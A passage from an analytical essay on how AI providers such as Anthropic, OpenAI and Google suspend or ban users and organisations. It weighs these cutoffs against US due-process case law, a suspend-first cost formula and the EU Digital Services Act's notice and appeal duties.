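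The sanction is also unclear. Sood (2026) noted in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the policy doesn't explicitly mention bans for abusing Claude, and that the main means of enforcement is Claude's ability to end a conversation. But the general sanctions clause lets Anthropic suspend or terminate access for any suspected violation. Kimmins pointed out that nobody knows how Anthropic will tell gratuitous cruelty from frustration. An outsider who saw a full transcript could probably recognise the worst cases but would have to guess about the rest. Ending the conversation is a fitting sanction for such a vague rule, because a user who has done nothing wrong can start another one.

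### Subscriptions in other companies' tools

Providers sell access in two main ways. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, mostly to use the provider's own apps, while API customers pay by usage. Outside developers have built agents, programs that let a model carry out long tasks by itself. Some subscribers connected these agents to their flat-fee accounts, typically through OAuth, a login method that lets one program act through an account with another service. An agent that runs all night can use far more computing power than a monthly fee pays for.

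Anthropic restricted the use of subscriptions through third-party tools in stages. On 9 January 2026 it began to block outside tools that posed as Claude Code, its coding program, according to AI Hackers' *Anthropic TOS changes 2025*. In February it told subscribers not to use their logins in third-party agents such as OpenClaw and to buy API access instead, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users*. From 4 April it required Pro and Max subscribers to pay separately for use through such tools. Anthropic said the reason was strain on its systems, according to Guavy's *Anthropic Restricts Third-Party Access to Claude AI Platform*, which put the cost of a heavy user's agent session at an estimated $1,000 to $5,000 for one day.

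The October 2025 Consumer Terms already prohibited automated access unless the user had an API key or Anthropic had "explicitly" permitted it. This might have suggested that subscribers couldn't use their logins with outside agents, but because Claude Code also works automatically and accepts subscription logins, they would have needed to know which tools Anthropic approved. The AI Report described the February change as an update to the Consumer Terms, yet the terms on Anthropic's website in June still bore the October date. Anthropic may have changed how it read the old clause without rewriting it. The November Usage Policy is much clearer, barring services that route requests through consumer subscriptions or misrepresent which product is making the request.

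Google's users had a worse experience, by their own account. One person on the developer forum had used a Google login to connect Antigravity to OpenCode, another outside coding tool, and Google disabled the service in their account without warning. The user offered to stop using the tool immediately and asked for the account back. Another had written an extension to link two of Google's own products. A third, who also used OpenCode, asked whether they had broken any rule. One user had sent three appeals and received no reply. Another opened Antigravity and found that access had returned, also without a message. A respondent on the forum wrote that they had shared the complaints with an internal team.

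The people complaining felt wronged, and some may have left out relevant facts. But several describe the same sequence, and the notice they quote would not have helped them find the rule, because it didn't make clear whether Google objected to the outside tool, the login method or something else.

Such cases give a provider little reason to skip a warning, because a subscriber who runs a coding tool uses the company's computing power but doesn't usually endanger anyone. Anthropic's January block stopped the unapproved connection and could leave the subscription otherwise intact, so a user blocked by mistake lost access to a tool but could keep the account. OpenAI took a different approach to model routers and gateways, which pass their customers' requests on to its models. It announced on 21 October 2026 that such services would need its approval from 20 November, according to EconoTimes'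 *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Operators had 30 days to apply or find another supplier. The services must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations.

### Competitors

Commercial interest was more obvious when Anthropic cut off Windsurf, the coding startup that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy in 2025. Windsurf complained of short notice and said it had wanted to pay for the full capacity. Anthropic replied that it was reserving scarce computing capacity for lasting partnerships, but its cofounder's remark that selling Claude to OpenAI would be "odd" suggests rivalry mattered too. Both motives may have applied, since a company short of capacity has to turn some customers away and has reason to start with a rival's future subsidiary.

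Later that summer Anthropic ended OpenAI's own access to the Claude API. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had breached its terms by using its coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI answered that AI companies routinely test one another's models to measure progress and improve safety, and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

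In OpenAI's case, Anthropic could at least cite a rule. Its Consumer Terms forbid using the service to develop competing products, and it invoked a similar restriction against OpenAI, a business customer. Outsiders could see that such a rule existed, but to judge whether OpenAI broke it, they would need to know what its staff did with Claude. Comparing Claude's answers with GPT-5's is ordinary testing, but using code from Claude to build GPT-5 would clearly break the rule. The rule is also very broad, because Anthropic sells a coding tool and many startups that build coding tools on Claude arguably compete with it. If Anthropic acts only against the few it comes to see as a threat, the published rule does little to limit whom it cuts off.

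No conduct rule explains the Windsurf cutoff, so even an outsider who knew all the facts could not have predicted it from a list of prohibited uses. Anthropic could have published a rule for this situation, for example that once a competitor agrees to acquire a company, Anthropic may stop supplying it after a stated notice period. Publishing such a rule would not have helped anyone misuse Claude, and Windsurf could have arranged a second supplier before entering talks with OpenAI.

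### Ownership from unsupported regions

Anthropic's rule on foreign ownership is much easier to check. The company already refused to serve certain countries, including China and Russia, but firms from those countries could still get access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) excluded organisations controlled through ownership from an unsupported region, wherever they operate. This included any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. The rule could affect firms including ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

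Anthropic argued that authoritarian governments can compel such companies to share data or help intelligence services, whatever their employees prefer. It also worried about distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers, and about these firms competing with American and allied technology companies. A commentator quoted in Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) called the policy the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major US AI company.

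The version that took effect in November 2026 covers an organisation if it is incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, or if people or organisations there control it or own a majority stake in it. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic called the change a clarification. The Russian business newspaper Kommersant presented it as a tightening in *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026). It reported that the rule applies regardless of employees' citizenship or where they live, and also covers access through cloud platforms and resellers. It linked the change to Anthropic's stock market listing and a wish to remove revenue from customers who break the regional rules. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) pointed out that the rule dated from the previous year.

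Both descriptions have some basis. The 2025 rule already excluded organisations controlled from unsupported regions, but its 50% example mentioned only corporate owners. A firm in Cyprus whose majority owner was a private individual living in Moscow could therefore have disputed whether the 2025 rule applied to it, which the new wording no longer allows. The difference matters to a customer who believed it was complying, because a provider that calls a change a clarification implies that the customer was in breach all along. Anthropic announced the new wording 35 days before it took effect, which gave affected customers some time to make other arrangements.

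Anyone who knows where a company is headquartered and who owns it can usually tell whether Anthropic may cut it off. Control without a majority stake is harder to judge, and employees may not know who ultimately owns their employer. The rule is also harsh on people who lose access to Claude without having done anything suspicious, such as an accountant at a Russian-owned food company in Dubai. Still, Anthropic has published the rule and the reasons for it, and outsiders can see when Anthropic departs from it.

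### Bans after identity checks with Russian passports

The published regional rule concerns where people are and who controls their organisations. In October 2026 some users began to suspect that Anthropic was also excluding people by nationality. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported that users had written on Reddit, X and Telegram that Anthropic banned them immediately after they uploaded Russian passports for an identity check. One was a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Claude is officially available. He used Claude for work, and Anthropic had charged him for his subscription two days before the ban. People with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia had similar complaints. One user could export old chats but did not regain the account on appeal.

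A user in Georgia posted what appeared to be the ban letter. According to the letter, staff had reviewed "a large number of signals associated with your account that violate our Usage Policy", but it did not identify any rule that the user had broken. The wording treats the signals themselves as violations, when a signal such as a foreign phone number or a VPN is only evidence that someone may have broken a rule about location.

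Anthropic has explained its identity checks only in general terms. It may ask for them when someone wants certain capabilities, or as part of routine security, safety and compliance work, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). An outside company, Persona, collects the document and sometimes a live selfie, and Anthropic can look at the records when reviewing an appeal. When Meduza and Tech Times UK published their reports, Anthropic had not commented on the Russian complaints or confirmed that nationality caused the bans, and nobody had independently authenticated the letter.

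Chinese passport holders reported mixed results. One said that a reviewer accepted the passport but that Anthropic later revoked access. Another passed a check on 31 October, faced a second on 12 November and then lost the account, while others continued to use Claude, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). By then, Anthropic had not published how many identity checks it had carried out or how many accounts it had closed after them.

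These mixed results suggest that Anthropic doesn't ban all Chinese passports, but they leave open whether it treats Russian passports differently. One innocent explanation for the bans is that it uses a passport as evidence of location, alongside other signs such as earlier logins from Russia. According to Meduza, the reported bans affected people outside Russia who had no residence permit in another country, which would fit a policy of asking for proof of residence. The New Zealand case fits less well, though a reviewer might have decided that a temporary visa was not enough. People who passed the check had less reason to post about it, so the complaints can't show how often a Russian passport led to a ban.

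If Anthropic did ban people for their citizenship alone, it went beyond its published rule, which lists supported countries and does not mention nationality. It would also have done what it forbids its users to do, since its Usage Policy bars discriminatory practices based on national origin. A government can order nationality limits, but the reports on these bans mention no such order. If the bans were actually based on location, they may have followed the rule, but neither the users nor anyone else could check.

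Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing whether a passport from an unsupported country can by itself lead to a ban, and what other proof of residence it accepts, such as a visa, a lease or a local tax record. Some people would try to forge these documents, as some already try to disguise their location, but the man in New Zealand would at least have known to send his visa along with his passport.

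## Notice, reasons and timing

The man in New Zealand learned that Anthropic had doubts about his account only when he lost access to it. Anthropic could have told him first and given him a few days to send more documents, and this would have done little harm even if he had turned out to be in Russia. It could hardly give the same few days to someone using Claude to break into a hospital's computers. American courts have long decided when officials may act first and hear the affected person afterwards. Their answers don't bind companies, but they offer a standard for judging providers.

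### The test in Mathews v. Eldridge

The usual test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received federal disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency reviewed his health and told him by letter that it had tentatively found he was no longer disabled. He disputed this in writing, but the government stopped the payments. He could still get a full hearing, though at the time people in his position waited more than a year for the result. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to the hearing before the payments stopped.

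In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), the US Supreme Court ruled against Eldridge by six votes to two. The Court weighed the private interest at stake; the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure and the likely value of adding more; and the public interest, including the cost of the added procedure.

The Court accepted that a year without benefits could cause real hardship. But disability benefits did not depend on financial need, unlike the welfare payments in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), where the Court had required a hearing before payments stopped because a family wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while it waited. The risk of error also seemed modest, since most disability decisions rested on doctors' written reports, and a chance to speak in person would add little. If payments continued until a hearing, nearly everyone would ask for one, and the government would seldom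 get the money back.

Justice Brennan, dissenting, thought the majority was guessing about hardship. Eldridge's lender had foreclosed on his home, and he, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed. He would have received full back pay if he had won his hearing, but that would not have recovered his home. Similarly, a provider can refund a subscription after a successful appeal, but the user may already have missed a deadline or lost a client.

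When a provider cuts off a user, the private interest depends on what the user loses and for how long. The value of more procedure depends on whether the user knows something the provider doesn't. The owner of a stolen API key does, and so does a security researcher with written permission to attack the target system. A user who uploaded a catalogued child abuse image can seldom add anything that would change the decision. The public interest includes limiting both the harm that continues during a review and the time reviewers spend on it.

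A provider that uses this test should apply all of it. The Court allowed the government to stop payments after an exchange of letters partly because an administrative judge could later hear the case afresh and a court could then review it. Even before the payments stopped, Eldridge had received reasons and a chance to answer them. A provider that cuts off access without either, and offers only a form afterwards, gives its users much less than the government gave Eldridge.

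### Emergencies

In an emergency, officials may act without a prior hearing. LSU Law's *Emergency Decisionmaking* gives the example of seizing and destroying contaminated food.

The U.S. Supreme Court set out the conditions more fully in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). A federal law allowed inspectors to stop work at a coal mine immediately if it put the public in imminent danger, meaning that it could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm before the operator had time to fix the problem. Congress had in mind disasters like the 1972 Buffalo Creek flood, when a mine-waste dam collapsed and killed 124 people. The justices upheld the power because the law defined the danger specifically and gave operators a prompt hearing afterwards.

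For lesser violations, the same law required inspectors to notify the operator and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem. Inspectors could stop work only if the operator failed to do so. An emergency order lapsed after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing at or near the mine. Reviewers had overturned three such orders against one company, which had lost a significant amount of money, but the justices took the reversals as a sign that review worked. They added that a pattern of abuse might lead to a different result.

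Suspending someone before a hearing is also easier to justify if somebody else has already examined the evidence. A Pennsylvania state university suspended one of its police officers without pay after state police arrested him in a drug raid and charged him with a felony. In *Gilbert v. Homar*, Scalia (1997) explained for a unanimous Supreme Court why the university didn't have to hear the officer first. An independent body had found probable cause, which made a baseless suspension unlikely. The officer could also still argue his case later, whereas someone dismissed outright may have no real chance to change the decision. But the risk of error rose substantially once prosecutors dropped the charges, and the university took another 17 days to hear him. The Court left a lower court to decide whether that was too slow.

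AI providers usually have no such independent finding. A second classifier from the same company is a weak substitute, and so is a reviewer who sees only what the first classifier flagged. A tip from another provider or from the police is somewhat better if it is based on separate evidence.

### When to suspend first

A simple rule can combine these considerations. Let *p* be the chance that an account is dangerous, *H* the harm it would do in each hour it stays open, and *L* the hourly loss to an innocent user who is locked out. The provider should suspend first when:

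*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

The left side of the formula is the expected harm from an hour's delay, and the right side is the expected loss from an hour's mistaken suspension. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, Posner (1986) proposed a formula of the same form for judges deciding whether to issue an order before a trial. That case also concerned a kind of cutoff, in which a maker of surgical staplers had abruptly dropped its distributor. Posner wanted judges to choose the course that would "minimize the costs of being mistaken".

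Two invented cases show how the rule works: an account that may be helping to attack a hospital's network, and a subscriber who may be sharing a login with a friend.

| | Possible network attack | Possible login sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the suspicion is right (*p*) | 0.01 | 0.7 |
| Hourly harm if the account stays open (*H*) | $10,000 | $1 |
| Hourly loss to an innocent user (*L*) | $20 | $20 |
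| Expected harm from an hour's delay | $100 | $0.70 |
| Expected loss from an hour's suspension | $19.80 | $6 |
| First step | Suspend at once | Give notice |

The provider should suspend the account in the possible attack, even though it is almost certainly innocent, because a lot can go wrong while the provider waits. The account with the shared login is probably breaking the rules, but waiting carries very little risk, so the provider should send it a notice instead. Rearranging the rule gives the level of suspicion at which suspending first becomes worthwhile, *L* / (*H* + *L*), which is about 0.2% for the possible attack and 95% for the shared login.

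In the first case, 99 of every 100 users the provider suspends will be innocent. The rule therefore justifies only a short suspension while someone checks. Banning the user afterwards is a separate decision that calls for much stronger evidence than a 1% suspicion.

Whether the provider should suspend an account before reviewing it depends heavily on how quickly it can finish the review. If it instead gave the possible attacker 24 hours' notice and settled the case at the end of that time, the open account would cost an expected $2,400 in harm. Suspending at once costs an expected $19.80 for each hour until the review, or about $40 if the review takes two hours. After five days the expected loss roughly equals the $2,400, and after three weeks it is nearly $10,000, so giving notice would have been better. The provider could reasonably suspend even the possible login sharer at once if it could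 finish its review in less than about three hours.

Once a provider has closed a suspicious account, though, it has little reason to hurry, because further delay mostly hurts the user, whereas delay while the account was open was dangerous and might have embarrassed the company. The mining law addressed this by making emergency orders lapse, and a provider could similarly restore access automatically if it misses its own deadline. It would need an exception for the most serious suspicions, or an attacker could regain access just because the reviewers were busy.

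### Where the rule fails

The provider rarely knows *p*. A classifier's score is not the probability that a user is dangerous, and when violators are rare, most flags can be wrong even if the classifier is good. If the true chance in the first case were 0.1% instead of 1%, the expected cost would be $10 for an hour's delay and almost $20 for an hour's suspension, so the provider should give notice first. In *Uncertainty and the Standard for Preliminary Relief*, Lichtman (2002) raised a related objection to the courts' version of the test. He argued that judges are usually as unsure about the harms as about who will win, so they can't correct for one guess by relying on another.

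A provider can partly address this by testing a range of plausible numbers. For the shared login, giving notice is the better choice at any *p* below 95%, so the exact figure hardly matters. For the possible attack, the better choice depends on which plausible *p* the provider uses, which is a good reason to have a person look at the account within minutes.

The rule works even less well for catastrophic harms. If *H* is a billion dollars an hour, it favours suspending anyone whose chance of being dangerous exceeds about 1 in 50 million, which might include almost any biology student who asks about viruses. One remedy is to let the provider count the catastrophic harm only when it has specific evidence about the account, such as a request for a known step in making a weapon. The mining law similarly required inspectors to find an actual dangerous condition, beyond the general dangers of mining,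 before they closed a mine. The provider should also count only the harm that a cutoff would prevent. The operator of the covert platform for life scientists was back on Claude within days of Anthropic's ban, so that cutoff probably prevented less than the full harm at stake.

Another problem is that the provider estimates the harms to both sides itself and bears little of the user's loss. In Posner's court, a judge with no stake in the dispute estimated the harms, and the distributor that won the order had to post a $5 million bond in case the order proved wrong. A provider could voluntarily take on a small part of the user's loss, for example by crediting wrongly suspended customers with several times the fees for the period they missed. A customer's losses may be far larger, but even a modest payment would give the provider some reason to check its flags sooner.

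Posner did not want the formula to become a "quantitative straitjacket", and applying it that rigidly would suit AI providers poorly. It is most useful for identifying cutoffs that make no sense whatever plausible numbers are used, such as disabling a subscription without warning because its owner connected an unapproved coding tool.

### What a statement of reasons should contain

Whether notice comes before a cutoff or just after it, the user needs to know what to answer. In its letter to Eldridge, the agency made this clear by telling him that his diabetes was under control, that his back no longer seriously restricted him and that he no longer had disabling emotional problems. He could therefore reply specifically that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, although he still lost.

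A useful statement of reasons for a cutoff would cover the following points:

- which accounts have lost access, to what, and until when
- the clause of the usage policy that the provider applied
- the conduct, with approximate dates and the account or API key involved
- whether a person has reviewed the case or only an automated system
- how to contest the decision, what evidence would help, and when to expect an answer
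- what happens to the user's data and payments

A notice can cover all this in a few sentences, as in this invented example: "On 3 March, someone used your API key ending in 4F7 to ask for software that steals passwords. This breaks our rule on malicious code. An automated system flagged the requests and a reviewer read them. We have suspended this key but not your others. If you did not send these requests, reply with your access logs and we will answer within one working day." The owner of a stolen key would know at once what had happened. A thief would learn that the provider had noticed the requests, but the suspension would have revealed that anyway.

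Providers have good reasons to leave some details out of a notice. They may need to keep their detection signals secret, protect a person who reported the user, or stay silent while the police investigate. They also don't need to write individual notices to spammers with thousands of accounts. But these reasons seldom justify withholding the rule or the general conduct at issue. If secrecy is necessary, the provider can give a reviewer the whole file, tell the user that it has withheld something, and disclose more once the investigation ends.

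The Pennsylvania police officer's case shows what happens when an accused person gets only a hint of the evidence. At their first meeting, university officials told him that the state police had passed on information that was "very serious in nature". They did not tell him that it included a confession he had allegedly made, so he couldn't dispute it. Five days later the university wrote that it was demoting him to groundskeeper, citing that confession.

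### The notices users report

The notices that Claude users have made public are vaguer than that. In *Founder Story*, Amy describes how her father, a paying subscriber in California, lost access while working. The notice said that an internal investigation of "suspicious signals associated with your account" indicated a violation of the Usage Policy. Anthropic did not identify the clause or conduct at issue, either then or in its final reply three to four weeks later. Amy runs a campaign against such lockouts and tells only her family's side, but she has published a screenshot of the notice.

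Users in Russia received similar letters in October 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026). One recipient, the head of e-commerce at the Russian internet company Yandex, posted his letter publicly. Another user said he had paid $200 a month for more than a year. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Russia, so the most likely reason is the users' location, and Anthropic could have told them that. The letter Meduza reported from Georgia had much the same wording, although Claude is available there. Users in Georgia and Moscow would need to reply very differently, but they couldn't tell that from the letter.

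These examples come from people who complained, and Anthropic may send clearer notices to others. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, the company "may notify" a user with details and reasons after it acts against an account, which leaves it room to send nothing. EU law requires more of the services it covers, but elsewhere the quality of a notice mostly depends on the provider.

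### When a whole organisation loses access

The suspension of Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, shows how much more harm a vague notice can do to a company. Anthropic closed more than 60 of the firm's Claude accounts on Friday 17 April 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* quotes the email, in which Anthropic wrote that its systems had "detected a high volume of signals" that violated the Usage Policy, and that its team had reviewed them "to validate our system's findings". Employees lost their conversation histories and the integrations and saved skills that connected Claude to their work.

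The suspension was apparently a false positive. If so, either the human reviewers missed the mistake or the email described a review that had not really taken place. Tom's Hardware noted that nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether the company had restored access on its own initiative or in response to the bad publicity. That matters for fairness because a firm whose complaint didn't spread on X might have waited much longer.

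A reader of the Tom's Hardware article suggested that an employee might have asked Claude about something criminal. Nothing in the press reports supports this, but even if so, Anthropic could have suspended that employee's account and written to the firm's administrator about the rest. In the suspend-first rule, *L* is $1,200 for locking out 60 people at $20 an hour each. A 1% suspicion of a network attack would then no longer justify a cutoff, because an hour's suspension would have an expected cost of $1,188 and prevent an expected $100 of harm. The provider would need to be about 11% sure, or have grounds to think the whole firm was involved. A front company set up to resell access or run frauds might well meet that standard.

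Belo may not be the only such case. In the forum post *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, the user alpinisme, who works for an agricultural technology company, wrote that about 70 colleagues woke up one Monday to suspension emails. Each email looked personal and linked to an individual appeal form, so alpinisme first searched their own recent activity for a cause. They learned that everyone had lost access only through the company's chat system, and the firm's administrators had received no warning either. An anonymous post is weaker evidence than the Belo reports, but Anthropic could easily prevent the confusion it describes by sending one notice to the administrator and telling the other employees that the problem concerned the organisation.

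Anthropic has since described something closer to this. By late November 2026 it was telling users that if it pauses an organisation because of unusual activity, members whose own accounts are in good standing will see the organisation listed as on hold when they log in, and can click a button to request a review. This at least separates suspicion of the organisation from suspicion of its members, though the organisation still can't tell from "unusual activity" what to look for.

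### Softer measures

A provider can often reduce the danger without cutting off all of the user's access, which also makes it easier to justify acting quickly. If the provider suspects a network attack and blocks only security-related requests, an innocent user might lose $1 an hour instead of $20. Acting first then becomes worthwhile at a suspicion level of 0.01% instead of 0.2%. Anthropic already uses such narrow blocks for biology. OpenAI can stop a user from sharing particular content or hide a custom version of ChatGPT from its public store without closing the account.

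Warnings suit violations that do little harm while the user corrects them. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on thresholds of violating activity across the whole account. A firm with thousands of users may receive a warning because of a few of them, and it can block those users before Anthropic has to act against the whole account. A warning is a bad idea when the user could quickly copy what they came for or destroy evidence.

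Read-only access would let a suspended user see old conversations and files but not send new prompts. This would stop the model from giving further help, but an innocent user could still finish a report from existing notes. It would be unsuitable where the old conversations contain working malware or instructions for a weapon.

Data export serves some of the same purposes after a ban. Amy's father had no way to retrieve his conversations after he lost access. Anthropic now lets banned users log in to export their data or delete their account without contacting the company, though it may restrict the export depending on the violation. For an organisation on hold, Anthropic mentions only the request for review, which would have been little help to Belo's employees while they waited.

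Brooks (2023) argues that because judges will get to reconsider their preliminary decisions, they should give weight to choices that leave more room to change course. Bray, in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, similarly distinguishes orders that protect the court's final options from orders that preview its final decision. A suspension that keeps the user's data intact protects the provider's options, because if the provider deletes the data, a successful appeal can restore the account but not its contents.

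Businesses also need time to move to another supplier. The contract between the stapler maker and its distributor renewed automatically unless the distributor gave at least 90 days' notice. The maker tried to end it within days, when the distributor still held at least $10 million of unsold staplers. A company that has built its product on one provider's model would similarly need time to rewrite prompts, test a replacement and perhaps renegotiate with its own customers. A provider could promise a notice period, like the 30 days OpenAI gave model routers, before every cutoff based on price, ownership or competition, and reserve immediate suspension for accounts that might do serious harm during that period.

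## What the law requires of providers

A provider can drop a notice period it adopted voluntarily, but not one the law imposes. The European Union has gone furthest in making fair procedure compulsory, mainly through the Digital Services Act (DSA). Lawmakers designed it for companies that carry, store or publish other people's content, whereas a chatbot writes much of its content itself. It is therefore often unclear whether the DSA's detailed procedural rights apply when an AI provider closes a European user's account.

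### The DSA article by article

The DSA gives some groups of online services more duties than others. An intermediary service transmits, temporarily copies or stores information that its users provide. If it stores the information at the users' request, it is a hosting service. If it also makes that information available to the public, as a social network does, it is an online platform. Search engines count as intermediary services too. The table, based on the legal text from the Council of the EU, shows the articles that matter most for cutoffs.

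| Article | Services it covers | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | All intermediary services | Publish clear terms and enforce them with regard to fundamental rights |
| 15 | All intermediary services | Report on content moderation at least once a year |
| 17 | Hosting services, including platforms | Give a statement of reasons |
| 20 | Online platforms | Hear complaints about the decision |
| 21 | Online platforms | Take part in out-of-court settlement |
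| 23 | Online platforms | Suspend users who frequently provide manifestly illegal content |
| 24 | Online platforms | Report on outside disputes and suspensions |

Small companies are exempt from most of these duties, but not from Articles 14 and 17.

Article 14 comes closest to a general rule against arbitrary cutoffs. Providers must enforce their restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard to rights such as freedom of expression. A permanent ban for one plagiarised essay would be hard to defend as proportionate. Providers must also describe their moderation methods, including any use of algorithms and human reviewers, and tell users about significant changes to their terms. The article does not expressly require them to publish the sanction for each violation.

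Under Article 17, a hosting service that closes an account must tell the user what facts it relied on, whether it used automated tools, which clause the user broke, why the information in question broke that clause, and how to seek redress. A letter that mentions only "a large number of signals", like the one a Claude user in Georgia posted, would almost certainly fail to meet these requirements if Article 17 applied.

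The provider can still act quickly, because it doesn't have to send the statement of reasons before the restriction begins, only by the time it does. It doesn't have to send one to people whose contact details it lacks, or for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which is roughly spam. The law makes no separate exception for suspected hackers and fraudsters, but the statement only has to be as specific as is "reasonably possible under the given circumstances", which probably lets the provider keep its detection methods secret.

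An online platform must also accept complaints, free of charge, for at least six months after the decision. If a complaint shows that the user broke no rule, or that the conduct did not warrant the sanction, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, so the platform can't leave them entirely to software.

Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in highly complex cases. The user pays nothing or a nominal fee, and if the platform loses, it pays the body's fees. But the body's decision isn't binding, so a user who wins may still need to go to court to get the account back.

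Article 23 requires platforms to warn users who frequently provide manifestly illegal content and then suspend them for a reasonable period. A platform must consider each case individually, including how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what the user intended. It must also warn people who frequently file manifestly unfounded complaints, and then temporarily stop processing their complaints. This rule would help an AI provider whose appeals form attracted thousands of automated requests from a fraud ring.

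The reporting duties let outsiders see part of the process. Article 15 requires providers to disclose how many complaints they received, the median time they took to decide them, how often they reversed their decisions, and indicators of how accurate their automated tools are. Article 24 requires platforms to also report the results of out-of-court disputes and to send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database.

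Articles 17 and 20 apply only when a provider acts because information the user provided is illegal or violates its terms, which excludes many cutoffs. A ban over a prompt asking for malware meets this condition, but a ban for living in an unsupported country, having a Russian majority owner or failing to pay does not. A provider that bans someone for using a VPN could argue that it objects to the user's location, not to anything the user wrote. If that argument is right, the DSA would not have entitled the man in New Zealand to a statement of reasons even if he had lived in the Netherlands.

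### Which parts of a chatbot the DSA covers

The DSA applies only to intermediaries, which handle content provided by users, and a chatbot's answer is not provided by a user. Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) gives the example of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest services, could act against X but not necessarily against Grok.

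However, chatbots store prompts, uploaded files and old conversations, and users expect to find them later. This looks like hosting. The legal text gives little support to a provider who argues that the storage merely helps the model produce answers, because the definition of hosting, unlike that of a platform, has no exception for minor features.

Some features also publish what users make. OpenAI, for instance, has a public catalogue of GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users have customised. The recitals, or explanatory passages, of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) describe dissemination to the public as making information available to a potentially unlimited number of people. That description covers a GPT in a public catalogue but not a private conversation. The DSA's rules apply only to those of a company's services that fall within it.

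Anthropic reports on "some aspects" of Claude.ai, its consumer app. Its overview doesn't list them, but it describes blocking illegal web pages through an outside search provider, which suggests that web search is one. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search function, GPTs, the developer forum and the first version of Sora, a video generator. The letter refers to complaints under Article 20, outside settlement under Article 21 and suspensions under Article 23, so OpenAI evidently accepts that it runs at least one online platform. But it doesn't specify which "certain moderation decisions" users may contest, or which of the DSA's groups each service belongs to. OpenAI can report on ordinary ChatGPT conversations without accepting that users have a legal right to appeal a ban that arose from one.

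The next table applies the legal text to four hypothetical cutoffs. No court has settled these questions for chatbots, so the answers are interpretations of the articles.

| Reason for the cutoff | Statement of reasons (Article 17) | Complaint and outside settlement (Articles 20 and 21) |
|---|---|---|
| A user published a GPT that helps people commit fraud | Yes | Probably |
| A user asked for malware in a private chat | Arguably, since the provider stores the chat | Probably not, since nothing became public |
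| The provider thinks a user lives in an unsupported country | Probably not | Probably not |
| A company sent forbidden prompts through the API | Doubtful, since the provider mainly processes requests | Very unlikely |

The second case is harder than the table suggests because one account usually gives access to every feature. Suppose a novelist in Dublin has published a popular GPT, and OpenAI closes their account over a violent scene in a private chat. The novelist could argue that Article 20 applies because OpenAI ended their access to a platform over information they provided. OpenAI could answer that the novelist provided the information to a different service, one that publishes nothing. The novelist's argument seems stronger because Article 20 expressly covers account closures, but a user who never published anything would find it harder to make.

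Article 12 places a more modest duty on all intermediary services, which must give users a way to contact them that does not rely solely on automated tools. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page lists an AI chat interface as the contact point for EU users, and also gives an American toll-free number. Whether this is enough depends on whether users in Europe can reach a person.

### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

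On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. This category is for search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function had about 185.6 million in the six months to the end of September. The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it answers prompts partly by searching the web (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, 2026).

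The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies OpenAI. The Commission gave a deadline of January 2027, while The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* put it at the end of December. The two dates differ little if OpenAI received its notice on the day of the announcement. OpenAI has said it is preparing to comply.

One new duty is to assess systemic risks every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) expects these assessments to be demanding for AI companies because they update their models often. The risks include harm to elections, children, public health, freedom of expression and protection from discrimination. OpenAI must consider how its moderation systems and the enforcement of its terms affect these risks. For example, a pattern of wrongful bans against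 speakers of one language could belong in the assessment, and OpenAI would then have to take reasonable steps to reduce it.

At least once a year, an independent auditor will check OpenAI's compliance, including with Articles 14 and 17 where they apply. If the opinion is not fully positive, OpenAI has a month to set out what it will change or justify not making changes. It must also publish the audit, but can leave out confidential details. Researchers vetted by a regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks, and that data could in principle cover mistaken bans. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual revenue.

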